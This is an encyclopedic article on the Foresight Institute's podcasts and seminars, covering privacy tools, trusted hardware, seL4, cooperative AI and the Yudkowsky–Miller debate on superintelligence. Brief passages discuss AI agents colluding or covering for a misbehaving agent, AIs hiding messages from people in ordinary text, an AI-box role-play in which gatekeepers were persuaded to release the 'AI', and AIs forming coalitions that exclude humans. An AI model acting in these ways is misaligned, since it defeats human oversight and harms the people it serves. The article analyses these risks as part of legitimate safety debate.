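# The Foresight Institute's podcasts, recorded seminars and public media

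## What the institute publishes and how large its audience is

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco that supports science and technology too early or too ambitious for most funders. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986. Drexler was an early advocate of the institute's original cause, molecular nanotechnology, the idea that tiny machines could build objects by putting atoms and molecules in exact positions. The institute now also works on AI, neurotechnology, longevity and space. It gives grants, fellowships and prizes, runs workshops and conferences, and publishes recordings of many of the talks. It also publishes interviews under the heading of existential hope, a counterpart to existential risk that focuses on how the long-term future could go very well.

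AI was an early theme for the institute. In an interview with Intel, its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, pointed to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which paired molecular assemblers with AI systems that design what they build. The institute's working programme on AI came much later and grew out of computer security. The institute uses the phrase "intelligent cooperation" for using cryptography, secure computing and markets to let people and AIs cooperate voluntarily. By 2022 it was running a workshop on cryptography, security and AI together, which it described in its *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022).

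In August 2023 the Foresight Institute opened its first grant programme, for research on AI safety. Its *Foresight PitchDeck* (2023), a brochure for donors, lists three areas that the staff thought others were neglecting: neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer); cryptography and security; and scenarios in which many AI systems coexist safely. By October 2023 the programme had drawn more than 50 applications and the institute had approved two grants, of $52,682 and $70,000, according to its *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023).

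The Foresight Institute's own materials give both 1986 and 1987 as its founding year. The donor brochure gives 1986, but nearly the same sentence in podcast episode notes from as late as April 2025 has 1987. Both years appear a few lines apart on the page for the podcast's introductory episode, *What's Foresight?*. The closest thing to a record from the time is the National Museum of American History's *Foresight Institute Newsletter Collection*, an almost complete set of the quarterly newsletter that starts in 1987, although the museum gives 1986 as the first year of the collection as a whole. A newsletter can easily start some months after its organisation, so the 1987 issues are compatible with a founding in 1986. The institute's website also gives 1986 today, as did Duettmann when speaking to Intel. The 1987 date may come from the first newsletter, but that is a guess.

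### From newsletters to a podcast

The institute published on paper for its first decades. Its newsletter began as *Foresight Background* and became *Foresight Update*; the museum's set runs to January 2004. The institute also turned its conferences into books. The heavily illustrated proceedings of the First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology, which it sold by order form, contained 18 chapters of talks and panel discussions. They also reprinted an article by Drexler and the 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman speculated about building things atom by atom.

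The podcast, now called Foresight Institute Radio, dates from about 2021. In March 2026 Rephonic, a commercial podcast database, listed its launch as "5 years ago". In the notes to the introductory episode, the institute promised a portion of its public work "fitted for listening", including long discussions, short pieces, new episodes and old favourites. It referred anyone who wanted the technical presentations to YouTube. It also named three areas of focus: nanotechnology, biotechnology for longer health, and computer science for intelligent cooperation. AI was not among them, though a general description of the institute lower on the page does list it.

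Most of the material came from online seminars. In 2022 the Foresight Institute added neurotechnology and space to its seminar tracks, bringing the total to five. Each track had a group of about 200 scientists, entrepreneurs and funders who met monthly. The recordings often had more than one use. While Peterson, Duettmann and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller were writing *Gaming the Future*, a book about cryptography and voluntary cooperation, they invited speakers such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Peter Norvig to give seminars that would inform it. The talks went onto YouTube, and a version of the book appeared on the newsletter platform Substack. By then the institute was also publishing monthly interviews about existential hope.

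### The split of June 2025

Until June 2025, the institute released talks and interviews in one feed, the Foresight Institute Podcast, although a listener interested in one episode might have no particular reason to want the next. The directory Play Podcasts lists a ten-minute talk on the AI company Anthropic's safety policy on 4 April 2025 and a 56-minute interview about raising children three weeks later.

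The institute moved its interviews and talks onto separate feeds within a week. On 5 June it released a one-minute episode, Foresight Institute's *Introducing the New Existential Hope Podcast* (2025), on a new feed for interviews only. Conversations with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch followed the next day. On 11 June the institute renamed the old feed Foresight Institute Radio and told subscribers in a short notice that it would now carry talks from conferences and seminars. The older interviews stayed on that feed, so listeners will usually have to look for them among the talks. The tracking site Podstatus, in its entry for Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* (2025), listed only 11 episodes on the new feed in August 2025, too few to include the back catalogue.

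Two staff members, Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers, host the interviews. Duettmann also founded the Existential Hope website and has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, with a focus on AI safety. Erkers directs the Existential Hope programme, worked in publishing before that, and has degrees in comparative literature and the history of science, according to her Foresight Institute profile, *Beatrice Erkers*.

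Since the split, the institute has released interviews regularly and talks in occasional batches. At least seven interviews came out between 14 January and 2 April 2026, most between 45 and 90 minutes long, going by the dates on Apple's page for *The Existential Hope Podcast* and in the Foresight Institute feed. On the talks feed, the institute posted four talks on the day of the notice. Over the next three months it added only a teaser for one of the interviews and a four-hour debate on superintelligence between Miller and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rephonic's episode count had still not changed in March 2026. The institute later added batches of talks from two of its recurring Vision Weekend conferences, held in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025 and in London in June 2026.

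The same difference in status appears on the institute's *All Resources* page, where "our podcast" refers only to the interviews. The talks are in a separate archive of recordings, alongside workshop reports and a "tech tree" for secure AI, which maps the field's goals, the steps towards them and the obstacles.

### From the stage to the listener

The Foresight Institute hosts talks at conferences and in online seminars on Zoom, and announces both in a public calendar on the events site Luma. It posts videos of the talks, with slides, on YouTube and has pages for recordings on its website. It also releases some talks as audio and gives a few their own newsletter issue.

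Mary Lou Jepsen's talk "The handheld hospital" shows how long the institute can take to release a recording. Jepsen, an engineer and entrepreneur, spoke at Vision Weekend US 2024 about small devices that use ultrasound and infrared light for diagnosis and treatment. The ten-minute audio version came out on 11 June 2025, with a note directing listeners to YouTube for the slides. On 9 July the Foresight Institute newsletter featured the talk again under a new title, "How Light Could Revolutionize Medical Diagnostics". The delay could mislead listeners. According to Rephonic's summary of the episode, Jepsen said in answer to a question about timing that the devices would be in 100 clinical trials "next year". That meant 2025 when she spoke, but someone who heard the podcast on its release date would naturally have taken it to mean 2026.

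The most obvious loss in the audio version is the slides. An interview works well without them, but a technical seminar may depend on them. Privacy researcher Andrew Trask's April 2026 seminar, on tools for training AI systems on sensitive data without exposing it, runs to 51 minutes of audio, and the Foresight Institute again directs listeners to YouTube for the visuals in the episode notes.

The two feeds differ considerably in how much text accompanies the audio. Episodes on the interview feed link to a full transcript, and those from 2026 also have timestamps. The notes to the talks have no transcript link. Notes for the London talks of June 2026 include a biography and a summary of the argument, but those for the December 2025 talks repeat the same two sentences about the conference, so only the title indicates what each talk covers. Outside services partly fill the gap. Before the split,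 the institute recommended Fathom.fm, an AI tool for searching the audio, and Rephonic offers its own transcripts. Still, someone who wants to check what a speaker at Vision Weekend claimed about AI will often have to listen to the whole talk or rely on a machine-generated transcript.

### The size of the audience

The institute's public audience is probably in the low tens of thousands, counting all subscribers. This estimate is based on YouTube and email, and almost nothing is known about the size of the audio audience.

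The institute has not published download figures, the natural measure of a podcast's audience. It must have them, since Acast, which hosts both feeds, counts downloads for its publishers, according to the trade newsletter Podnews on its page for Foresight Institute Radio. Rephonic sells estimates to subscribers. The closest the institute has come to a public figure is a claim in its 2023 brochure that "listeners and readers" of the Existential Hope podcast and its accompanying artworks rose by 30%. The brochure gives no starting figure, so the rise could be 150 people on a base of 500 or 15,000 on a base of 50,000. Even a download count would need some care, since podcast apps fetch many episodes that nobody plays.

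The podcast's public ratings give only a rough idea of its audience size. In May 2026 Podnews showed an average of 4.9 stars from 16 ratings across Apple Podcasts and Spotify. In June 2026 Apple's own page for Foresight Institute Radio showed a perfect score from four ratings. Most listeners never rate a show, and the share who do varies too much between shows to estimate the number of listeners from 16 ratings. Sixteen is very few for a podcast about five years old, so a mass audience is unlikely, but the show could have a few hundred regular listeners or several thousand. The high average is even less informative, because people who dislike a talk on nanotechnology tend to stop listening rather than rate it. Subscriber counts from a single app are less useful still. Podcast Republic had 15 subscribers to the Foresight Institute feed in April 2025, but that mostly reflects how few people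 use the app.

Episode counts measure only output. One directory listed 161 episodes of the Foresight Institute podcast in late October 2024, and Podstatus listed 192 on 11 June 2025, so the combined feed was growing by roughly one episode a week before the split. Play Podcasts' listing stops at 194 episodes, the newest of which is the Yudkowsky and Miller debate. At least 16 later talks have appeared on Acast, bringing the total to 210 or more by November 2026.

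YouTube provides the best evidence of how many people watch the talks. The Foresight Institute reported just over 14,000 subscribers in 2022, up 21% on the year before. The only later figure, 25,300 in August 2025, comes from an unofficial mirror of the channel. If that is right, the channel kept growing by a little over 20% a year, which is steady but unspectacular. Views are a better measure of attention, since subscribers may no longer watch, though a view need not mean that anyone watched to the end. The only view count the institute has published is 50,000, for its most popular seminar of 2023. That is several times the channel's 2022 subscriber count, so most of the views probably came from people who did not subscribe. A typical seminar that year could easily have had a small fraction as many views.

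The Foresight Institute runs two newsletters. *Existential Hope*, which carries news of the interviews, had over 17,000 subscribers in May 2026. That is the largest recent figure for anything on the interview side, but it doesn't measure how many subscribers open the emails or play an hour-long episode. The general newsletter displays no subscriber total, only readers' reactions, the equivalent of likes. Across twelve issues from March to July 2025, the median was four reactions. The issue announcing the launch of an online course on AI futures got the most, 16, and the one announcing the Existential Hope Podcast's new home got three.

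## Seminar and conference talks on AI safety, cryptography and neuroscience

Recordings of the institute's Intelligent Cooperation seminar group go back to 2021. In *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann explained that the group would meet monthly for talks on chapters of the draft that became *Gaming the Future*. AI was only one of the topics, and early speakers included the economist Tyler Cowen, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. But Mark Miller already predicted at the first session that automated AI hacking tools would soon be probing every computer system constantly, and his prediction has held up well.

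### How the seminars connect to workshops, grants and the tech tree

When the Foresight Institute announced a follow-up to its 2022 workshop on cryptography, security and AI, it described the themes as "loosely based" on technologies in the book *Gaming the Future*. The next meeting, Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), brought in speakers from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as cryptographers. They discussed which problems cryptography and game theory could help to solve in AI alignment, security and coordination.

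The link to the grants is looser. Apart from neurotechnology, the 2023 grants programme covered almost the same subjects as the workshops. The institute mentions the two together but doesn't say that one led to the other. By 2026 it had made the connection explicit. Projects that began at its *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in Berlin, planned for about 80 people, could apply for its grants, and attendees voted on a $10,000 prize.

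The tech tree for secure AI came out in June 2025. It lists who is working on each problem and has a chatbot that suggests relevant papers, according to a Foresight Institute newsletter (2025). Its lead curator, the AI researcher Linda Petrini, presented it at a seminar of the Intelligent Cooperation group. In *AI Tech Tree Launch*, she promised to explain how "community input" had gone into it. That community may well have included seminar speakers, but a launch at a seminar is not evidence that earlier seminars shaped the tree.

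A simpler explanation for much of the overlap is that the same few people were behind all of it. In 2017, well before the group's first session, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a paper on decentralised ways to reduce risks from cyberattacks, nanotechnology and advanced AI. The seminars probably added contacts and details to a programme whose direction the three had largely settled.

### Andrew Trask on privacy tools

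Trask's April 2026 seminar for the group covered three privacy tools: federated learning, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. To see how they differ, suppose three hospitals want to train a model that spots a rare cancer in scans. None has enough patients alone, and none will hand over its records.

With federated learning, the records stay where they are. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out an updated model, and the cycle repeats. If training at the three hospitals raises a weight by 2, 4 and 3, the coordinator raises it by 3.

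Those changes can still reveal information about patients. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, can hide the changes from the coordinator. The hospitals send 2, 4 and 3 in encrypted form. The coordinator adds them without being able to read them and returns an encrypted 9. The hospitals decrypt it with a key the coordinator doesn't have and divide by three.

Neither tool stops the finished model from leaking what it has learned. Language models can memorise credit card and social security numbers and reproduce them on request, and *CS229br Privacy* (2022), a set of course notes, cites evidence that ten appearances of a detail in the training data can be enough. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. Take any two sets of records, D and D′, that differ in one patient, and any set of possible results S. A training procedure M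 is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding a patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so someone who studies the model learns very little about whether that patient was in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. Noise harms the model most when there are few patients, which was the hospitals' original problem.

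Trask thinks these tools are ready to move from research into everyday use. He is an expert but not a neutral one, since he founded OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds this kind of software. In *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, he observed that almost every solution on the institute's tech tree combines tools from different branches, yet nobody had worked out what the full combination would look like. He offered a design that, in his words, "theoretically addresses" many of the problems on the tree. He expected the last big obstacle to be incentives, namely who would want to build such a system and why they hadn't already.

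His answer is clearest in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, an essay he wrote with Lacey Strahm, OpenMined's head of policy. It argues that data is plentiful but AI companies lack access to it. The largest training set it lists is about 180 terabytes, while the world has digitised some 180 zettabytes. Owners withhold their data because a buyer can copy it, resell it and compete with them. Trask and Strahm would let owners control which AI predictions their data supports and be paid each time, much as musicians earn royalties. Users could choose which sources to rely on. Trask and Strahm call this attribution-based control and want the US government to fund it, as it funded the early internet.

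Those figures give a ratio of a billion, not a million, but the ratio compares filtered text with everything anyone has stored, including video, backups and duplicates. It therefore overstates how much more useful data there is, possibly by a lot. The point about hospitals doesn't depend on the ratio, because medical records are valuable for medical AI even if most of the world's data is worthless for training.

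Trask and Strahm's more important claim is that the overhead of the privacy tools is comparable to that of HTTPS, the encryption that web browsers already use. This is plausible for only some of the tools. Adding up encrypted weight changes, as in the hospital example, takes fairly little computation, but running a whole language model on encrypted data takes much more. According to sysdesign-wiki, an unsigned engineering reference, no homomorphic method is currently practical at that scale. Trask and Strahm's design avoids the problem by doing the heavy computation inside protected hardware, so it has that hardware's weaknesses.

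Other researchers are also less confident that the tools are finished. Mimee Xu, a presenter at the 2024 workshop, found in a doctoral thesis, *Better Incentives* (2025), that current methods tend to either make the resulting models worse or reveal sensitive information. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), on federated training across scientific institutions, still presents some components as demonstrators. One is for settings where participants need different levels of privacy. Another traces a leaked model to whoever leaked it, which is harder in federated learning because every participant has a copy.

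OpenMined concedes that privacy tools aren't enough. According to its *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, federated learning protects a hospital's records but gives the hospital no say over which predictions those records later support. So "ready to deploy" fairly describes federated learning among a few institutions that already want to work together. The complete system that Trask describes is still a proposal, and the incentive problem is a good reason to doubt that companies will build it soon.

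In AI safety, the tools have a more direct use in auditing. A developer may not want to show its model to outsiders, and an auditor may not want to reveal its tests in advance. At another organisation's meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed ways to run an audit without the developer sharing the model. Auditing may be the easier place to start, because it needs two willing parties but no new market for data.

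### Protected chips and a verified kernel

Two talks at the Berlin workshop dealt with the underlying hardware. Andrew Miller, a cryptography researcher unconnected with the book, gave one called "Everything is a TEE". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip that keeps data and programs hidden even from the computer's owner. The chip also signs a statement about which program it is running, a step called attestation. A hospital, for example, can check the signature before it sends any data.

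Miller worked on purely mathematical methods of protecting data before he turned to this hardware, and an interview on the podcast Zero Knowledge covers how his opinion of it changed. The hardware is fast because the chip computes on ordinary unencrypted data inside the protected area, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody tampers with the chip. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted attestation keys with equipment that cost about $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the signature, and the hospital would then send its records to a machine that doesn't protect them.

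How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a developer at the crypto company Ritual recalls a question about trusting a billion dollars to a decentralised network of these chips, as opposed to one in a Google data centre, and the answer, "No, but I believe we can get there." This is awkward for the Foresight Institute, which favours decentralised systems, because an attacker can own hardware in a network that anyone can join. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is similarly undecided about whether the security assumptions are good enough for monitoring AI.

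To its credit, the institute gave critics a place on the same programme. One Berlin speaker, who goes by Sudo ML, is designing open chips that users can inspect. The project description in Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* begins with a warning that trusted execution environments "are not as secure as we assume".

Rob Sison, of the University of New South Wales, introduced the workshop to seL4, a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Gernot Heiser, who leads Sison's group, describes seL4 in *The seL4 Foundation* as the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. That proof dates from 2009. The group later extended the proofs to the compiled program that runs on the processor and to the kernel's enforcement of security rules.

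A proof like this rules out whole classes of bugs that testing might miss, but only within what the specification covers. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, discussed two gaps, one of which is timing. If a spy program and a hospital's program share a processor, the kernel can stop the spy program from reading the hospital's memory, but both programs still use the same cache, a small store of recently used data. When the hospital's program loads something, it may push out the spy program's data, which slows the spy program's next read. The delay reveals which part of memory the hospital's program used. The remedy is to divide the cache where possible, wipe what can't be divided, and make each switch between programs take a fixed time. Sison's group has built this for seL4 and is working on the proof that it holds.

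The other gap is between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Developers rely on the seL4 manual, but the existing proofs don't yet establish everything the manual leads them to expect. According to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News*, the Foresight Institute awarded Heiser and Sison a grant in March 2026 for work on a closely related problem, connecting proofs about ordinary programs to seL4's specifications. The institute had invited existing grantees to Berlin, so the grant may have led to the talk.

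Mark Miller told the first Intelligent Cooperation session that people have known how to build secure systems since the 1970s but markets don't reward it. Weak demand is surely part of the problem, but the history of the seL4 kernel shows that much of the engineering is also unfinished. Heiser pointed out in *It's time for truly secure operating systems* that 15 years after the original seL4 proof there was still no provably secure operating system, because drivers, file systems and everything else outside the kernel also need to be correct. He added in a keynote abstract that seL4 is difficult to deploy.

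### Cooperation, company policy and safety as a business

Lewis Hammond, then a doctoral student at Oxford and acting head of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued that most AI safety research focuses on one system at a time. In *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, he defined his field as research that improves the ability of AI agents to increase the joint welfare of humans and machines. For example, two fishing companies might each have an AI agent that maximises the catch, exactly as its owner wants. Each agent would pass a safety test on its own, but together they would collapse the fish stock and leave both owners worse off.

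It is a good argument for a neglected kind of test. But an agent that is better at cooperating is also better at colluding, for instance by fixing prices with other agents or covering for one that misbehaves, so who benefits from the cooperation matters as much as how well the agents cooperate. Duettmann evidently saw the risk of collusion, since *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop Introduction* includes ways to avoid it in the list of workshop topics.

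In April 2025, the Foresight Institute released a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it published a third version of the policy, which introduced regular public risk reports and dropped the commitment, still in place at the time of the talk, to stop training whenever the required safeguards weren't ready.

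According to the Foresight Institute, Marius Hobbhahn argued in June 2026 that some safety tools can both reduce the risks of highly capable AI and make money, and that the field needs more founders willing to build them. He runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents as they work.

This is convincing for a product like Watcher. A company loses money when its coding agent deletes a database, so it will pay to prevent that. But some of the worst risks fall mainly on people who aren't customers, and no single buyer has much reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive everyone. Outside evaluators, including Apollo, often have limited resources and little view of how developers build their models, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Their limited resources suggest that the market has not been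 funding this work generously. Apollo also works with several of the companies whose models it evaluates, and if more founders followed its example, more evaluators would depend on the goodwill of the developers they assess. Hobbhahn is probably right that products can pay for a useful part of AI safety, but they are unlikely to pay for all of it.

### What neuroscience could offer AI

The neuroscience talks are more speculative. Some speakers want to use ideas or data from the brain to understand and improve AI, and others use AI to study the brain.

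Tom Burns proposed associative memory as a way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An associative memory stores patterns so that a fragment can bring back the whole, as a few notes can bring back a song. In a transformer, the attention step compares the current word with earlier ones and blends in information from the closest matches. It is well established that this is mathematically equivalent to one retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory. Looking for stored memories inside a large model to explain why it gave a particular answer is a much bigger step, and is still a research programme.

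David Markowitz's talk was titled "Brain Tuning: Using Human Brain Data to Improve AI". In brain-tuning, researchers further train an already trained language model on recordings of people's brains during natural activities such as listening to a story. The hope is that brain activity contains information about perception and thought that people never write down. Early results from other researchers, described in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, indicate that the method can make a model's internal activity more similar to the brain's. These researchers wanted a better model of the brain for neuroscientists to study. Whether the same training makes AI more capable or safer is a separate question, and similarity to a brain does not guarantee safety, because people can also behave dangerously.

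The Foresight Institute is backing a related project, described on its 2026 page *Ninon Lizé Masclef*, to build a benchmark that measures the distance between a model's representations and those of the human brain. The benchmark is meant as a safety test, but it will work as one only if a larger distance turns out to predict worse behaviour.

The Foresight Institute recorded a ten-minute talk by Viren Jain of Google on connectomics and AI in December 2025. Connectomics is the mapping of the connections between neurons. Researchers image brain tissue in extremely thin layers and use AI to follow each neuron from one layer to the next, which would take far too long by hand. In 2024, researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. It is still uncertain whether such maps will lead to better AI, since a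 wiring diagram doesn't by itself show how strong the connections are or how they change with learning.

### Doubts about scaling and a rapid take-off

Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has given the institute at least two talks on scaling, the practice of improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power. In the first, released in June 2025, she reviewed scaling's successes, from the early GPT models to systems that spend longer working on each answer. She ended by asking whether the field might need to move from transformers to designs closer to the brain. In London in June 2026, she argued more firmly that scaling is not sufficient, because current training produces systems that fail on problems unlike their training data and can't keep learning without forgetting what they knew.

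AI has continued to improve quickly since that talk, and by late 2026 it was proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of her argument, at least in its strong form, since nobody had a proof to include in the training data. It is weaker evidence against the second part, because a model can prove a theorem today and start its next task having learned nothing from the experience. Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind, who spoke at the same conference about AI assistants with lasting memory, also treated their design as an open scientific problem. The recent results also do not show that scale alone was responsible, because developers changed their training methods at the same time.

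Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and clean-energy investor, expressed doubts in 2026 about a rapid take-off, in which AI systems design better successors so quickly that society has no time to react. Fast progress alone doesn't refute him, because a take-off requires each round of improvement to make the next one come sooner. That could fail if new ideas become harder to find or experiments have to wait for more chips. But AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so sceptics now have to explain why this won't keep shortening the time between improvements.

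## The debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Miller on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Miller both think people could build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They disagree about what to do before that happens. Christine Peterson moderated their debate, which lasts four hours and twelve minutes. The video was online by 5 September 2025, the date of *ASI Risks* (2025), a Lifeboat Foundation blog post that embeds it. The Foresight Institute released the audio on 24 September.

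Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Until about 2022 its staff worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. They have since turned to warning the public, as MIRI (2025) explained in a fundraising appeal. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out between the two releases of the debate.

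Miller is chief scientist at Agoric, a company that works on smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically. He is also a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, which hosted the debate, and wrote *Gaming the Future* with Peterson and Duettmann. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he sees large programs and large societies as similar systems, according to Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller Fireside Chat on Computational Market Places*.

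The Foresight Institute subtitled the debate "Similar premises, opposite conclusions". According to the notes to *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, both men take the extreme risks seriously and want AI to benefit humanity. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Miller thinks a ban would increase the chance of a singleton, a single agent or authority so powerful that it has no rival. He considers a singleton the greatest danger and prefers a multipolar future, in which many humans, institutions and AI systems hold power and check one another.

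### Miller's case for divided power

In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Miller thinks this story misdiagnoses the danger. According to the Foresight Institute's notes to his earlier talk "Paperclips and Pyramids", he is more worried about one entity gaining unchecked power. The pyramids in the title are presumably what a pharaoh can make everyone else build. An AI, company or government with a stupid goal does limited damage as long as others can stop it.

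Banning superintelligence could produce a singleton. An authority able to inspect every data centre and overrule any government would already be close to one. And if most developers obeyed the ban while one government carried on in secret, that government might reach superintelligence far ahead of any competitor. Outside the institute, one contributor to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of the book, similarly feared that promoting its view could lead to "intense centralisation of AI development".

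However, the objection assumes that without a ban the leading developers would stay close together. In a rapid take-off, a lead of a few months could be enough for one developer to leave the rest behind, which would produce a singleton even without a ban.

Miller instead treats civilisation itself as the superintelligence that matters. In its notes to another of his talks, the Foresight Institute wrote that nobody knows how to align a general AI with human goals, but that people have long experience of aligning organisations. In CEO Interviews' *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, Miller listed some of the methods, including democracy, the rule of law, separation of powers and auditing, and described them as ways to divide power and then recombine it for human benefit.

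*Gaming the Future* extends this approach to AI. When Miller and colleagues introduced the draft at their first seminar, he said that people were building many AI systems for particular tasks, and that society was evolving along with them. As these systems became more intelligent, they would, like people, pursue their goals in a world largely shaped by other agents. This description has held up less well than his prediction about AI hacking tools, because the leading AI companies now aim for AI that can do anything a human can. MIRI's *The Problem* starts from that aim.

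The two men also discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The example is slightly awkward for both of them, because the crowd played far better than nearly all its members could have alone but still lost to one person.

The book calls for institutions that reward cooperation. Its standard is the Pareto improvement, a deal that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Eric Drexler, who developed the idea with Miller, adds that automation could make the economy so large that fighting over shares would be foolish. If output grew a hundredfold, someone with a tenth of it would have ten times what the whole world used to produce. But this gives a superintelligence a reason to cooperate only if it can't easily take the other nine tenths.

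### Yudkowsky's case for a treaty

Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters much who builds superintelligence, because he expects whoever builds it to lose control. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, he estimated that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it wouldn't kill literally everyone, could take at least 30 years. He argued that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn if the first superhuman AI killed everyone.

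Yudkowsky wants the treaty's ban to cover every government and company, because a ban with exceptions is of little use if a single failure anywhere would kill everyone. He would enforce it with limits on computing power and, as a last resort, airstrikes on data centres that break them, including those in countries outside the agreement.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the assumption that lessons from weaker AI won't apply to stronger AI. Developers often make mistakes with current models and survive to correct them. Yudkowsky answers that a method can work well on an AI too weak to overpower anyone and still fail on the first one that can. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that the methods will fail.

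Yudkowsky doesn't expect rival AIs to protect humanity. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals and predicted that they would cooperate and leave humanity out. On this view, adding more AIs doesn't help if none of them cares about human survival.

### Whether rival AIs would combine against humans

Miller and Yudkowsky spent about half an hour on coalitions and bargaining power, judging by the chapter times that the Lifeboat Foundation copied from YouTube. The video description links to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper in which Yudkowsky and five colleagues worked out how programs could cooperate with each other.

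In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for proof about the other. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, and let □P mean that P is provable. If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so

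□P → P.

Anyone who can read the code can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, if □P → P is provable, then P is provable. So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, both FairBots find it and cooperate.

FairBot defects against humans because nobody can read a person's source code and prove what they will do. This is a small model of the future Yudkowsky fears, in which AIs can make binding agreements that humans can't join.

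Duettmann is more hopeful about similar research. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, she suggested that AIs able to check each other's intentions could support much more cooperative institutions. She also acknowledged that AIs might collude against people, for example by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

A reasonable reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI that helps other AIs seize human property has to wonder whether it will be next, so the weaker AIs have a reason to defend rules that protect everyone. Human societies have long relied on a similar incentive. But the FairBot result undermines this reply, because AIs that can prove things about each other could agree to rob humans and prove that they would stop there.

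Unlike FairBot, today's AI models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove how one will behave in a negotiation. Both Yudkowsky's coalition and Duettmann's institutions are therefore speculative, although AIs could also cooperate without such proof, as people do. Yudkowsky hasn't shown that rival AIs would unite, but Miller's plan has the heavier burden of proof because it depends on AIs respecting human interests even after humans have little left to offer them.

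### Verified software and faulty memory

Miller's plan also depends on software that an AI can't break. In 2024 he cited seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof, as evidence that defenders "can have an absolute advantage over attackers", according to CEO Interviews. If he is right, the boundaries between AIs, companies and people could hold even against a far more intelligent attacker.

The Rowhammer attack is a problem for this claim. A program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference changes data in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to access. Those rows may hold the table that records which parts of memory each program can use. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so an attacker could get past the kernel this way without finding a mistake in the proof.

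Engineers can make an attack harder by using memory that corrects its own errors, or by running a computation on several machines and comparing the results, as blockchains do. But each fix relies on its own assumptions about the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways round the defences that chip makers added against Rowhammer. A superintelligence might not need a technical flaw. In role-playing experiments in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and persuaded some of the human gatekeepers to let him out. Verified software would be a great improvement on what most people use now, but "absolute" is too strong a word for its security.

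AI models have become much better at breaking into ordinary computer networks, which fits Miller's long-standing complaint that the world's software is insecure. But these networks don't run on formally verified systems like seL4, so attacks on them are poor evidence about whether his proposed remedy would work. AI has also become good at writing machine-checked proofs, which could make verified software much cheaper to produce.

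### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The debate's last main topic was the comparison with nuclear weapons, which took about eleven minutes. The history supports Yudkowsky in one respect. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later there are nine. Governments limited the spread without creating a world government. International inspectors have a narrow job and the great powers are still rivals, so a ban on a dangerous technology need not lead to a singleton.

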